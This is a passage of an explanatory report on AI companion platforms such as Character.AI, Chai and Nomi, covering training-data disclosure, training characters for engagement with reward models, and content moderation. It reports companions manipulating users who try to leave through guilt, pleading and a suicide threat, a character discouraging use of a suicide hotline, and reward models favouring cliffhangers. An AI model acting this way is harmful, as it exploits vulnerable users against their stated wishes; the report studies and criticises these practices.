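The table shows that a company used a screening tool, but not how much the tool caught. eSafety asked for error rates and received almost nothing it could compare. Chub AI had no error rates, Nomi had stopped recording some of them, and Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI replied that its methods did not translate into a single error rate. Those methods included measuring recall, the share of harmful items that a tool finds, and precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Those two figures would have been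 a good answer to the question, but eSafety's summary does not include them.

eSafety did no technical tests of its own and withheld some details from publication. Companies are expected to answer such notices truthfully, which makes the answers stronger evidence than a blog post. They are still the companies' own descriptions of themselves.

### Character.AI's documents about its training data

Character.AI's privacy policy of July 1, 2026 links to an article documenting the company's training data, according to Terms.Law (2026), a site that reviews online terms. The policy itself lists broad sources, including users' chats and voice recordings and, in the May 2026 version recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), publicly available information from the internet. Terms.Law found it unclear which kinds of training apply to which users.

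Character.AI has a separate page about model training. BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* reports that the company trains on chats by default and documents an opt-out only for people in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. Martisiute (2026), in *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide*, looked for the opt-out setting and could not find it. The company told users that it takes steps to remove personal information before training.

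ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to the site, found that the company removed a link labelled "About our Model Training" from the footer of its Safety Center on June 16, 2026. This made the information harder to find from the Safety Center, where a parent might start looking, but the company may not have deleted the page itself.

Character.AI's privacy policy lists categories of data but doesn't name datasets. "Publicly available information" could mean encyclopedias, fan fiction, pornography or all of them, and the proportions would greatly affect how a character behaves. The policy also covers Character.AI's own data collection, so it can't show what data Alibaba or Meta used years earlier.

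Large AI companies are also often vague about their training data. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains that a California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 categories of information. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, in datasets of trillions of tokens. Meta, which hosts characters on its own apps, mentions licensed data, public Instagram and Facebook posts, and people's interactions with its AI features. Neither description is detailed enough to show whether a particular book or forum was included.

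### How the record compares with a system card

Leading AI labs usually publish a system card when they release a major model. The cards vary, and the labs write them about their own products, but what they usually contain is a reasonable standard for comparison.

| Item | Usual contents of a leading lab's system card | Public record for Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model that the report covers | Kaiju's three sizes, the types of model in use in 2025, and Qwen3-235B, named by a supplier |
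| Training data | General sources, often with a cut-off date | General sources, and the company's account to eSafety of its screening |
| Safety tests | Methods and scores, often beside those of earlier models | A statement to eSafety that the company regularly red-teams every model in production |
| Known failures | Examples of bad behaviour that testers found | General remedies, such as retraining classifiers, without the failures behind them |
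| Changes over time | A new report or an addendum for later releases | Posts and interviews about the move to open models |

The gap is smallest for training data, where the labs also disclose little, and Character.AI's answers about screening are in some respects more specific than a typical model card. The gap is much wider for safety tests and known failures. Red-teaming every model is good practice, but outsiders cannot judge whether the models did well without knowing the number of attacks and the share that succeeded. Less is public about the other companies. Chai said it tests models before release and regularly afterwards. Chub AI and Nomi tested only some of their models, and Chub AI made no changes in response to the tests during the three months.

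Technical reports can also be more informative than Character.AI's posts without being system cards. In June 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) published one for its model MAI-Thinking-1, which has 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. The report gives scores on named tests, including 52.8% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and states that Microsoft trained the model from scratch without using other companies' models as teachers. Other researchers can compare those scores with their own, but they can't reproduce a rise in "engagement" on a private app.

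A platform that builds on an open model can't rely on that model's system card alone. The original developer tested the model as released, normally as a helpful assistant. The platform then adds a creator's instructions and tunes the model for role-play, which may weaken its safety training. Results for Qwen or Llama would therefore be a starting point, and someone would have to repeat the tests on the version that plays the characters.

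Version records would help with individual complaints as well. Suppose a character gives a teenager dangerous advice in March and a researcher can't reproduce it in June. The company might have fixed the problem, replaced the model or changed a filter, or the model might have produced different words by chance. Character.AI's posts describe only families of models and general methods, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

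Competition is one documented reason for keeping such details private. In an article about OpenAI's and Anthropic's California filings, the business news site PYMNTS reports that companies consider details of their datasets competitively sensitive. Character platforms may have the same concern, but the article is not about them.

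## Training characters on what keeps users talking

People who chat with a character leave a record of how they reacted to each reply. They might ask for a different answer, rewrite one of the character's lines, give a reply four stars, or close the app and never return. A platform can turn all of this into training data without paying anyone to judge the replies.

Chai has published more than any other character platform about training characters for engagement, meaning how much and how often people use them. It did so mostly in papers from 2023 and January 2024. The models in those papers are now old and small, but the papers are still the most detailed public account of how a platform does this training.

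### The signals

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe Chai's early method and define four measures:

- Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per session.
- The retry rate is the share of replies that users asked the app to regenerate.
- Star ratings run from one to four. The app asked for them on 5% of replies.
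- Retention is the share of new users who are active on a later day, usually the 30th.

Chai's users could also edit a character's reply, which gives the company an example of what they wanted it to say.

These signals are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, so the ratings did little to separate good replies from average ones. A retry doesn't always mean a reply was bad, either. MiniMax, which owns Talkie, found that its users regenerate most at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they want that moment to be perfect.

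To train on conversation length, Chai labelled each reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 2 and a conversation of six exchanges, the first four replies count as engaging and the last two do not. The label does not depend on why the conversation ended, so if a user stops because her boat has arrived, the character's last two replies still count as not engaging.

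A reply that wishes the user goodnight is usually the last one in its conversation, so the rule will nearly always label it as unengaging. A model trained on such labels would probably learn to give polite farewells low scores, though Irvine and colleagues do not discuss this.

### Best-of-N selection

Chai used the labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. For a reply r and the conversation so far h, the score is

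R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h)

where y = 1 means that the reply is engaging under the rule above. R(r) is therefore the estimated probability that the user will keep talking.

When a user sends a message, the language model writes N different candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score:

r\* = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N}

"Argmax" means the candidate with the largest R. Suppose N = 4 and K = 2, and Ines has just typed, "I should get some sleep." The candidates and scores here are invented.

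| Candidate reply from Silas | Score |
|---|---|
| "Aye. Blankets are in the chest." | 0.31 |
| "Storm'll be gone by morning. Rest." | 0.27 |
| "Sleep, then. What time's your boat?" | 0.52 |
| "Funny. The last guest in that room never told me what she heard." | 0.78 |

The app sends Ines only the fourth reply. It sounds like Silas, so neither she nor his creator would have much reason to suspect that a reward model chose it. This can happen without anyone at the company writing a rule about keeping people awake.

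Best-of-N leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but it can greatly change what users see. Suppose one candidate reply in ten contains a cliffhanger and the reward model always scores those highest. With one candidate, 10% of the replies users see contain a cliffhanger. With four, the share is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), and with 16 it is 81%.

Chai's reward model usually received only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or somewhat under 200 words. In a long chat, that input probably didn't include the creator's description of the character, so the model could not score replies on how well they suited the character.

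### Chai's live tests

Chai tested the method on its app's users. The baseline was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary chat data made it bland. One group got the baseline, and another got the same model with a reward model choosing among four candidate replies. The company tracked both groups for at least 12 hours.

With 12 million training examples, a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue made conversations 51% longer than the baseline, and one that predicted retries made them 21% longer. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5.

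Going from four candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by another 14% but quadrupled the cost of writing replies. When Chai added one second to the wait for each reply, conversations became 3% shorter. The paper's summary gives a gain of "up to 70%", which may combine two results, since a 51% increase followed by a 14% increase comes to about 72%.

A longer test followed new users for 30 days. It compared three reward models with the baseline.

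| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of the baseline group had still been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that share to about 13%. The margin of error on the retention figures is around 4.5 percentage points.

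Chai assigned users to groups at random and planned for at least 10,000 people in each group of the retention tests, so the results are good evidence that the reward models kept people on the app. However, the paper reads like an unfinished draft, with the letter X in several places where a number should be. Chai released the conversations and labels it used, so outsiders can train a similar reward model, but only Chai can repeat the tests on its users.

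### Blending several models

In a second set of tests, Chai combined three open models, two with 6 billion parameters and one with 13 billion, and chose one at random, with equal probability, to write each reply in a conversation (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Blending Is All You Need*). Each model read the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies, so their styles influenced one another.

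Chai compared the blend with each of its parts and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 over 30 days. The blend beat all of them on engagement while using about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's computing power per reply. The paper gives the size of the groups as 5,000 users in one place and at least 10,000 in another.

The blend of three small models may have beaten GPT-3.5 because Chai had adapted the small models to its users. Chai had fine-tuned them on conversations and used a reward model to choose their replies. It apparently did neither for GPT-3.5, which it could reach only through OpenAI's servers. The comparison between the blend and its component models is fairer, because all of them had the same advantages.

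### What Chai has done since

Chai later began changing the language model itself. According to a timeline published by Chai Research, in May 2023 the company used PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, "to decrease the probability a chat session ends". PPO adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. In March 2024 the company added DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and credited it with a 20% rise in engagement. It credited GRPO, which learns by comparing several replies to the same prompt, with another 15% in March 2025.

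Chai continued to use best-of-N alongside these methods. In an early 2025 interview with Latent Space, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, said that the app generated 16 candidate replies for every message. The reward model needs the complete candidates before it can compare them, so Chai shows each reply all at once, while many chatbots display each word as the model produces it.

Beauchamp also explained how Chai had cut its model tests from weeks to hours. Users see replies from two models and pick the better one, and after about 5,000 replies the company can rank a new model against the rest. He said the company could discard the bottom 80%.

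Such a test measures which reply people like at that moment, which may differ from what they would want after a month. Beauchamp himself said he could make any model "20% funnier" by training it to swear, and asked whether that improvement was real or superficial. Chai had used safety tests to deal with such problems, but he said the company generally fixed the issue within a month and no longer needed the test.

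The later entries in Chai's timeline are openly commercial. In November 2025 the company began training larger models with the goal of "increasing user revenue and screentime". The next month it deployed two models with 235 billion parameters each, and reported that screen time and revenue both rose by 25%. Chai gave no group sizes or description of the tests, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the 2023 papers.

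### Which companies train on users' chats

eSafety found that Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all used chat histories to fine-tune their models in 2025. All three used both individual histories, which can tailor replies to one person, and collective histories, which affect everyone. Chub AI did not use either kind for fine-tuning.

Training on an individual's history could reinforce whatever that person already talks about, and eSafety warns that this may lead a user down an unsafe path. If a company trains on many users' histories together, one group's harmful conversations could influence the replies others receive, unless the company filters those conversations out first. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all said they did.

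The finding doesn't prove that all three companies trained their models for engagement, since a company could use old chats to teach a model to remember names or stay in character. There is some further evidence for Character.AI, which said in an August 2025 post that models tuned on user feedback had increased engagement. Nomi told eSafety that it used reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the regulator's summary does not specify what the feedback rewarded.

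MiniMax is more specific about Talkie. In its account of MiniMax-M2-her, a role-play model released in January 2026, it says it trains on signals such as whether users regenerate a reply and how long they stay. It first tries to remove misleading signals, discards those below a minimum quality standard, and stops training early if the replies become too alike.

Companies and researchers disagree about how much it helps to use each person's history. Beauchamp told Latent Space that people's tastes are so similar that optimising for everyone at once works very well. MiniMax reports that even niche characters have loyal users, who leave if the model drifts towards an average style. *Rushes* (2026), a dataset of choices that people made in unfolding stories, supports MiniMax. A simple model based on each person's past choices predicted their next choice better than leading language models did.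 The researchers warn that such methods could also help companies build addictive products, and their licence prohibits malicious use.

### Does engagement training harm users?

Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating. This is often true, since people stop talking to a character that forgets the plot. But someone who stays up every night talking to a character, and has stopped seeing friends, would also score high on conversation length and retention. None of the published tests asked users whether they felt better or worse, or whether they wished they had stopped sooner.

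In Chai's 30-day test, the reward model that produced the longest conversations had the smallest effect on retention. If two measures of engagement can diverge that much, neither is a safe substitute for a measure of well-being. MiniMax nevertheless calls session duration a "high-fidelity predictor of satisfaction", without giving the data behind the claim.

A user's goodbye is a useful test because the user's wishes are clear. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six apps reply to one. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two people checked them for six tactics, including guilt, withheld information and descriptions of physically holding the user back.

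| App | Replies judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish, a well-being app | 0% |

Without Flourish, the average is 37.4%. The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", but the "users" were simulated and the chats were very short.

The team then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly gave each person one of six replies, then let them leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four replies, which used guilt, pressure or restraint, kept people for 42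 to 63 seconds.

Questionnaires linked the longer stays to curiosity and the extra messages to anger, rather than to enjoyment. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where people kept writing, they said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, and one person told the pleading chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

This is good evidence that a conversation can run longer than the user wanted. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because the participants were paid strangers who stayed for an extra minute or so. In another experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such replies. But this may not deter companies from every tactic. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at noticing manipulation that appeals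 to their curiosity, which was also the most effective tactic.

The study also can't show that engagement training caused the replies. Chai has described training its models to keep sessions going, yet it had the lowest rate of such replies among the five companion apps. Its filters or choice of characters might explain this, and the researchers reached Chai through an automated connection that may not have behaved exactly like the app. Romance novels in the training data, or a creator's description of a possessive boyfriend, could also lead a language model to write a character who grabs someone's arm at the door. The researchers treat the difference between Flourish and the other apps as a sign of what the designers intended, but the apps differ in many other ways.

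MiniMax, the company behind Talkie, tests role-play models on whether each reply contains a "hook" that invites an answer, and counts a missing hook as a fault. That makes sense in the middle of a story, where a flat reply leaves the user with nothing to respond to, but the same standard would also mark down a simple goodnight when the user is leaving. MiniMax does not say whether it makes an exception for goodbyes.

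Simulating a user who leaves after five messages can't show what happens in a long relationship. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The saved chats show that such behaviour happens outside the laboratory, but the participants volunteered through social media, so the study can't establish how common it is.

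A direct test would randomly assign users to versions of a model with and without engagement training, then compare their sleep, loneliness and ability to stop chatting. In 2023, Chai already had most of what it needed to run such a test, but it would have had to add a questionnaire.

### Chai's case that safety keeps users

Chai has argued that protecting users is good for business. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023), Lu, Korshuk and colleagues gave new users one of five versions of a GPT-J model and measured how many came back after 30 days. A separate classifier scored the safety of 10,000 replies from each version.

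| Version | Safety score | Retention compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels | 50.5% | baseline |
| Also trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' edits, with unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then trained on all users' edits instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a filter that rejected unsafe replies | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The last version kept the most users, which supports the paper's claim that moderation need not spoil the experience. But in the third and fourth rows, training on all the edits retained more users than training on only the safe ones, although it produced the least safe model of the five. The unfiltered set was larger, which may explain part of the difference. The paper gives no group sizes or margins of error for these results.

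*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) presents the company's training, moderation and audits as a success and calls the app a "safe and nurturing environment". The "Family Friendly Score" that Chai later reported to eSafety counts pornographic replies when people use a model, and Chai said it also tracks how often conversations turn to prohibited topics. Penalising such replies during training is a sensible answer to the problem Beauchamp described with swearing. Chai has not published the scores alongside its engagement gains, so outsiders can't tell whether improving one worsened the other.

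These safeguards also aren't designed to detect emotional pressure to keep talking. The classifier in the 2023 experiment detects toxic language, and the Family Friendly Score counts pornography, so a model could score well on both while telling every user who tried to log off, "Please don't leave, I need you."

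## How platforms filter and moderate characters

Training makes some replies less likely but can't rule them out, so platforms also use filters and moderators. A company can check a character's text when the creator saves it, and then check each message a user sends and each reply the model writes. After that, it depends on users to report problems, staff to review the reports, and its own willingness to remove characters and ban accounts. Character.AI's guidelines describe a mix of automated tools, human reviewers and restrictions built into the models, according to ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure*.

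### The creator's text

Platforms can stop harmful characters most efficiently at the creation form, where one check can prevent thousands of conversations. A blocklist of forbidden words and phrases can catch slurs, the names of notorious killers and openly sexual descriptions of children. A classifier may catch descriptions that avoid the forbidden words.

In a statement quoted in Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025), Character.AI said it used industry-standard blocklists along with its own. The character creation form checks for slurs and profanity, but Kieserman and colleagues still found a character described as a "pedophile". They reported it to the company, and it was still on the site several months later. A basic blocklist should have caught that word, though one case can't show how often the check fails.

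Even a perfect check of the creator's text would miss many problems that arise in conversation. Nothing in Silas Crane's definition would worry a moderator, but the model could still make him possessive, or Ines could steer an hour of conversation towards self-harm, and either problem would appear only in their chat. A check can also easily flag a harmless character, such as a murderer in a detective story whose definition is full of threats.

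In its published rules, JanitorAI tries to separate fictional villains from real ones. It allows characters who commit murder, kidnapping or stalking if the story is clearly fictional and doesn't encourage real crime, but it bans characters based on real criminals, cases or victims. For example, a character can belong to "the mafia" but not to Cosa Nostra. JanitorAI's *Suicide And Self-harm* allows suicidal thoughts in a serious story as long as the text doesn't glamorise suicide or provide methods.

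Moderators can usually look up easily whether a killer really existed, but they still have to use their judgement on most villains, because whether a fictional killer "encourages" crime is a matter of opinion.

Platforms can also relabel a character or make it harder to find instead of removing it. If a dark character lacks the proper warnings, JanitorAI's moderators correct its tags, and they remove the character only if its creator misuses tags repeatedly or maliciously. Chai told eSafety that it takes characters out of its public feed and default search when a classifier flags them as inappropriate for children.

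### How many harmful characters researchers found

The broadest published count comes from Graphika's *Character Flaws*, a 2025 report by a company that studies online communities. Its analysts searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for characters that were active on January 31, 2025. They looked for three categories:

- **Sexualised minors.** The analysts found more than 10,000 characters, nearly all of them on Chub AI. The other four platforms had just over 100 between them.
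- **Eating disorders and self-harm.** The report gives no total. Some characters acted as friends who shared the user's habits and others as abusive coaches, and several had received thousands of chats.
- **Hate and violent extremism.** No platform had more than 50 such characters, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. They included mass shooters, Nazis and racist caricatures.

The difference between Chub AI and the other platforms is probably real, but the counts may exaggerate it. Creators on Chub AI labelled these characters openly, which made them easy to find. On a platform that removes characters with such labels, creators have a reason to leave them out, and a keyword search will miss those characters. Graphika's analysts also didn't chat with the sexualised characters, so the counts reflect what creators advertised.

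The extremist characters may have had many users despite their small number. A month earlier, reporters had found that one Character.AI character based on a school shooter had more than 157,000 chats.

In CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, Daniel Siegel, one of the report's authors, said companies such as Character.AI more likely lack resources and experience than have bad intentions. He said many are small start-ups, and that their incentive to moderate varies. Software might help small teams by predicting from characters' profiles which ones are likely to behave unsafely.

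### The user's message

Platforms can check a user's message to stop a request before the model answers it, or to show a crisis line to someone who writes about suicide. Character.AI told eSafety that it used both classifiers and blocklists for this. Chub AI used only a blocklist, and only for child abuse material. Chai sent flagged messages to a separate model trained to reply that the request was inappropriate.

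Character.AI also used a tool called PhotoDNA to compare uploaded pictures with known abuse images. Tools like this can recognise images that investigators have already catalogued, but not new ones.

These checks have failed on very plain language. In late 2024, shortly after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Futurism reporters typed at least nine direct statements of suicidal intent into the platform's chats without triggering the pop-up that offers help. When the pop-up did appear, they could ignore it and keep chatting. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that one character discouraged the reporters from contacting a suicide hotline.

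By mid-2025 Character.AI was directing all users to sources of help if their message matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. A longer list would catch more of the direct statements, but people often describe despair without using any obvious term.

eSafety's account of Chai is inconsistent on this point. Its key findings state that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. A later passage quotes Chai as saying that its replacement model offered "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Chai was still rolling out a system for refusing and redirecting such messages, which may explain the discrepancy.

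### The model's reply

A check on the character's reply can catch harmful text whether it came from the creator's definition, the model's training or the user's coaxing. It can also catch a harmful answer to an innocent question, which a check on the user's message can't. But a classifier that scores one reply at a time may miss harm that builds up slowly. For example, a character could talk a user out of phoning her friends over the course of 20 replies, each of which would seem harmless by itself.

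eSafety asked the four companies which of their models had checks on messages and replies. It covered three kinds of material, namely child sexual exploitation and abuse, self-harm and pornography. The percentages are shares of each company's models between July and September 2025.

| Service | Checks on users' messages | Checks on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 100% | 89%; the other 11% were out of scope |
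| Chai | 33%; none on 22%; an outside host handled 11%; 33% were out of scope | 22%; none on 11%; 67% were out of scope |
| Chub AI | 56% for child abuse material; none for self-harm or pornography | None; 11% were out of scope |
| Nomi | 67% for child abuse material; 50% for self-harm and pornography | 50% for child abuse material; conflicting figures for self-harm and pornography |

"Out of scope" mostly means models that don't write replies. Character.AI therefore reported checks on every model where eSafety expected them. Chub AI had no checks on its replies and relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content.

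Chai used a reward model to prevent harmful replies, presumably by giving unsafe candidate replies low scores. The exception was a model hosted by an outside partner, which checked users' messages but not the model's replies.

eSafety's text and figure captions contradict each other about Nomi. According to the text, Nomi did not check replies from 17% of its models for self-harm or from 33% for pornography. The captions give these shares as 83% and 67%. If Nomi had six models, the fewest that fit these percentages, either one or five of them lacked a self-harm check on replies.

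The captions are somewhat more plausible. If they are right, Nomi checked its replies most widely for child abuse material, as it did with users' messages. In both versions, some models had no check, including Nomi's main proprietary model according to the text, and this matters more than the exact percentages.

### The dispute over sentiment analysis

Sentiment analysis classifies the tone of text as positive, negative or neutral. eSafety asked the four companies whether they used it to detect conversations that were getting worse, and all said no.

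Chai said it deliberately avoided the method, calling it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". If a user plays a widow mourning her drowned husband, nearly everything she types will be sad, but the story may be what she wants. Chai instead used what it calls intent classification, which tries to identify the goal of the conversation. That should allow the widow's grief but not a request for a way to die.

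eSafety accepts that some forms of sentiment analysis struggle with intent and coded language. It argues that a suitably tuned language model can interpret context and detect when a conversation starts to move towards self-harm. The platform could then offer safer replies, limit the chat or alert its staff.

eSafety and Chai disagree less than they appear to. eSafety defines sentiment analysis by tone but defends it by describing models that interpret intent, which is roughly what Chai says it already uses. Chai's objection is convincing against a tool that measures only tone, but less so against one that follows a user's mood over weeks. Someone can become steadily more hopeless without asking for anything prohibited, and a classifier designed to detect prohibited requests might miss this.

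Neither side has published a test on real role-play conversations. Any such tool also depends on people typing how they feel, which many don't. eSafety surveyed Australian children aged 10 to 17. Among those who said an AI companion or assistant had made them feel bad, only 10% told the AI every time or most of the time, and another 35% told it sometimes.

Nomi relied on the language model itself to recognise distress and respond with empathy. Character.AI said it was developing a sentiment analysis tool.

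### How well the filters work

eSafety received no comparable error rates for the filters, just as it received none for the tools that screen training data. Chai said its safety systems often give a yes-or-no answer or follow simple rules, so they don't produce a standard confidence score. A weak blocklist and an excellent classifier would both count as a check in the coverage figures.

All four companies red-teamed at least some of their models to look for gaps. None used the formal AI safety frameworks that eSafety listed, though Character.AI said its work aligned with the frameworks' principles.

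The companies described what they changed afterwards. Character.AI retrained classifiers, added new ones and wrote policies for risks it had not previously covered. Chai retrained its classifiers and improved its checks on users' messages. Nomi tested its proprietary model with thousands of users and held back models that failed on self-harm.

After the reporting period, Nomi also added to every companion's prompt a hidden instruction to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. Such an instruction is quick to add but weak by itself, because a model doesn't always follow its prompt, particularly when other text in the prompt conflicts with the instruction.

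### User reports

Users see conversations that no moderator has read, so they can report problems that the software missed. But users who deliberately ask for a prohibited scene have little reason to report it, and in a private chat no other user is there to do so.

The companies told eSafety how many reports worldwide they had confirmed as breaches of their terms between July and September 2025.

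| Service | Pornography | Child abuse material | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Chub AI | not covered by its terms | 47 | not covered by its terms |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Character.AI's figures add up to 5,333 confirmed reports, or about 58 a day, for a company that reported about 20 million monthly users. The total could be low because the filters worked well, because few users filed reports, or because the company rejected many reports. eSafety published figures only for confirmed reports, so outsiders can't calculate the share that the company rejected.

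A low number of confirmed reports can be a poor measure of how much harmful content a platform hosts. In January 2025, Graphika found more than 10,000 characters on Chub AI that creators had labelled as sexualised minors. In the third quarter, Chub AI confirmed 47 reports of child abuse material, all about drawings and all from "trusted flaggers", meaning people or organisations with recognised expertise. Chub AI may have removed many of the characters by then, but if it didn't, user reports caught almost none of them.

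### Human reviewers

Software is bad at judging whether a threat is part of a story, but a human reviewer can read the whole conversation to decide. On September 30, 2025, Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety. Sixteen were moderators, 11 of them contractors. Five were engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 had other safety roles.

Chai reported 6.5 safety staff, counting moderators and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff. Nomi said its seven employees shared the work. eSafety considered the number of safety staff limited at both Chai and Character.AI, although it noted that they made up a substantial part of Character.AI's workforce.

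Character.AI's sixteen moderators can't read every new character. The company told Forbes in January 2025 that users created "hundreds of thousands" a day. At 200,000 a day, each moderator would have to review 12,500, or one every 2.3 seconds of an eight-hour shift, with no days off. Together, they could plausibly handle 58 confirmed reports a day, along with a larger number of unfounded ones. The company therefore has to use software to choose which characters moderators review, and anything the software and users both miss will probably stay on the site.

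### Removing characters and banning accounts

The best-documented test of Character.AI's enforcement involves characters that glorify mass killers. Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) described dozens of characters based on school shooters and their victims, as well as re-enactments of real attacks. Many of the characters presented the killers as friends or boyfriends. The reporters could open all the shooter characters from an account registered to a 14-year-old, and the site did not intervene when they wrote that they wanted to attack a school.

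Character.AI's terms prohibited "excessively violent" content and the promotion of violent extremism. One creator had more than 20 characters, almost all based on young murderers, including five versions of the Sandy Hook killer. Futurism emailed the company about three of those five and a few characters by other people. Character.AI did not reply, but it deactivated the three Sandy Hook characters. The other two Sandy Hook characters stayed online, as did the creator's account and many of the creator's other characters based on killers.

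In January 2025, Character.AI told Forbes that the creators had broken its rules and that it had removed the characters mentioned in the article. It also announced a narrower selection of characters for minors. Harrison Dupré then reported in *Character.AI Says It's Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* that the company had emailed a teenager's account to recommend a character based on a real school massacre. This could happen unintentionally if the recommendation system doesn't receive the moderators' decisions or works from an incomplete list.

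In March 2026 Futurism searched again and found characters based on at least 11 mass killers, including four from the earlier investigation. One account had 24 such characters. Their creators used the killers' real names and photographs, so a keyword search could find them. The company did not immediately comment.

A blocklist of the killers' full names would have caught many of these characters. It would also have blocked some innocent characters who share a killer's name, but moderators could have restored those. Character.AI removed the examples that journalists sent but did not keep similar characters off the site, which supports Harrison Dupré's description of the company's approach to safety as "deeply reactive".

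The companies also differed in how they treated users who sought child abuse material. Character.AI suspended or banned users when it detected new material in a reply, but not when the material appeared only in the user's message. It reported known abuse images in users' messages to NCMEC, the US centre that collects such reports, but did not report new material there. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly sought abuse material, a penalty eSafety considered inappropriate for unlawful material. Chub AI said it deleted the user's account and notified the authorities when it detected abuse images.

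Creators who lose a character or an account may not learn exactly why. JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary*, updated in June 2026, says that moderators' decisions are final and that moderators will give only a general reason. Character.AI's guidelines allow permanent bans and reports to the police, but ConductAtlas found no appeal process in the guidelines.

### Complaints about too much filtering

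Many users think the filters are too strict. Kieserman and colleagues found that some Reddit users complained that characters became sexual or violent when they didn't want it, while many others complained that the role-play wasn't explicit enough. Graphika analysed the most popular posts from eight Reddit forums about chatbots and found that recommendations of less restricted platforms were one of five main themes. Strict filtering on one service may therefore lead some users to switch to one with weaker protection.

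Complaints that a filter misses harmful replies and that it blocks harmless ones can both be true of the same filter, because harmful replies are rare. Suppose a model writes 1 million replies, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful replies but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The filter stops 900 harmful replies and misses 100, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92% of the replies it blocks are harmless.

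A better classifier, or one that reads more of the conversation, could catch more of the missing 100 and interrupt fewer ordinary stories. Context helps because the same threat means different things in a pirate story and in a quarrel about the user's real family.

Users also lose characters for reasons unrelated to safety. Harrison Dupré reports in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They're Not Coming Back* that the company confirmed deleting many fandom characters to comply with copyright law, but didn't say whether the rights holders had asked it to. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* describes upset fans and a company statement that covered copyright and safety removals together. Readers could learn little about safety from a removal total that combined the two.

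### The numbers needed to judge moderation

Large social networks publish some figures on moderation. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025. Its report, made under the European Union's Digital Services Act, also covers user appeals and the accuracy of its moderation. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an overview and data in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* in February 2026. Character.AI does not appear to have published anything comparable.

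The most basic figure is prevalence, the share of all replies or characters that are harmful. A company can estimate it by having people judge a random sample. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten. Character.AI told eSafety that it does "prevalence testing", so it probably has these figures. Prevalence should also account for use, because a harmful character with 100,000 chats matters more than an unused one.

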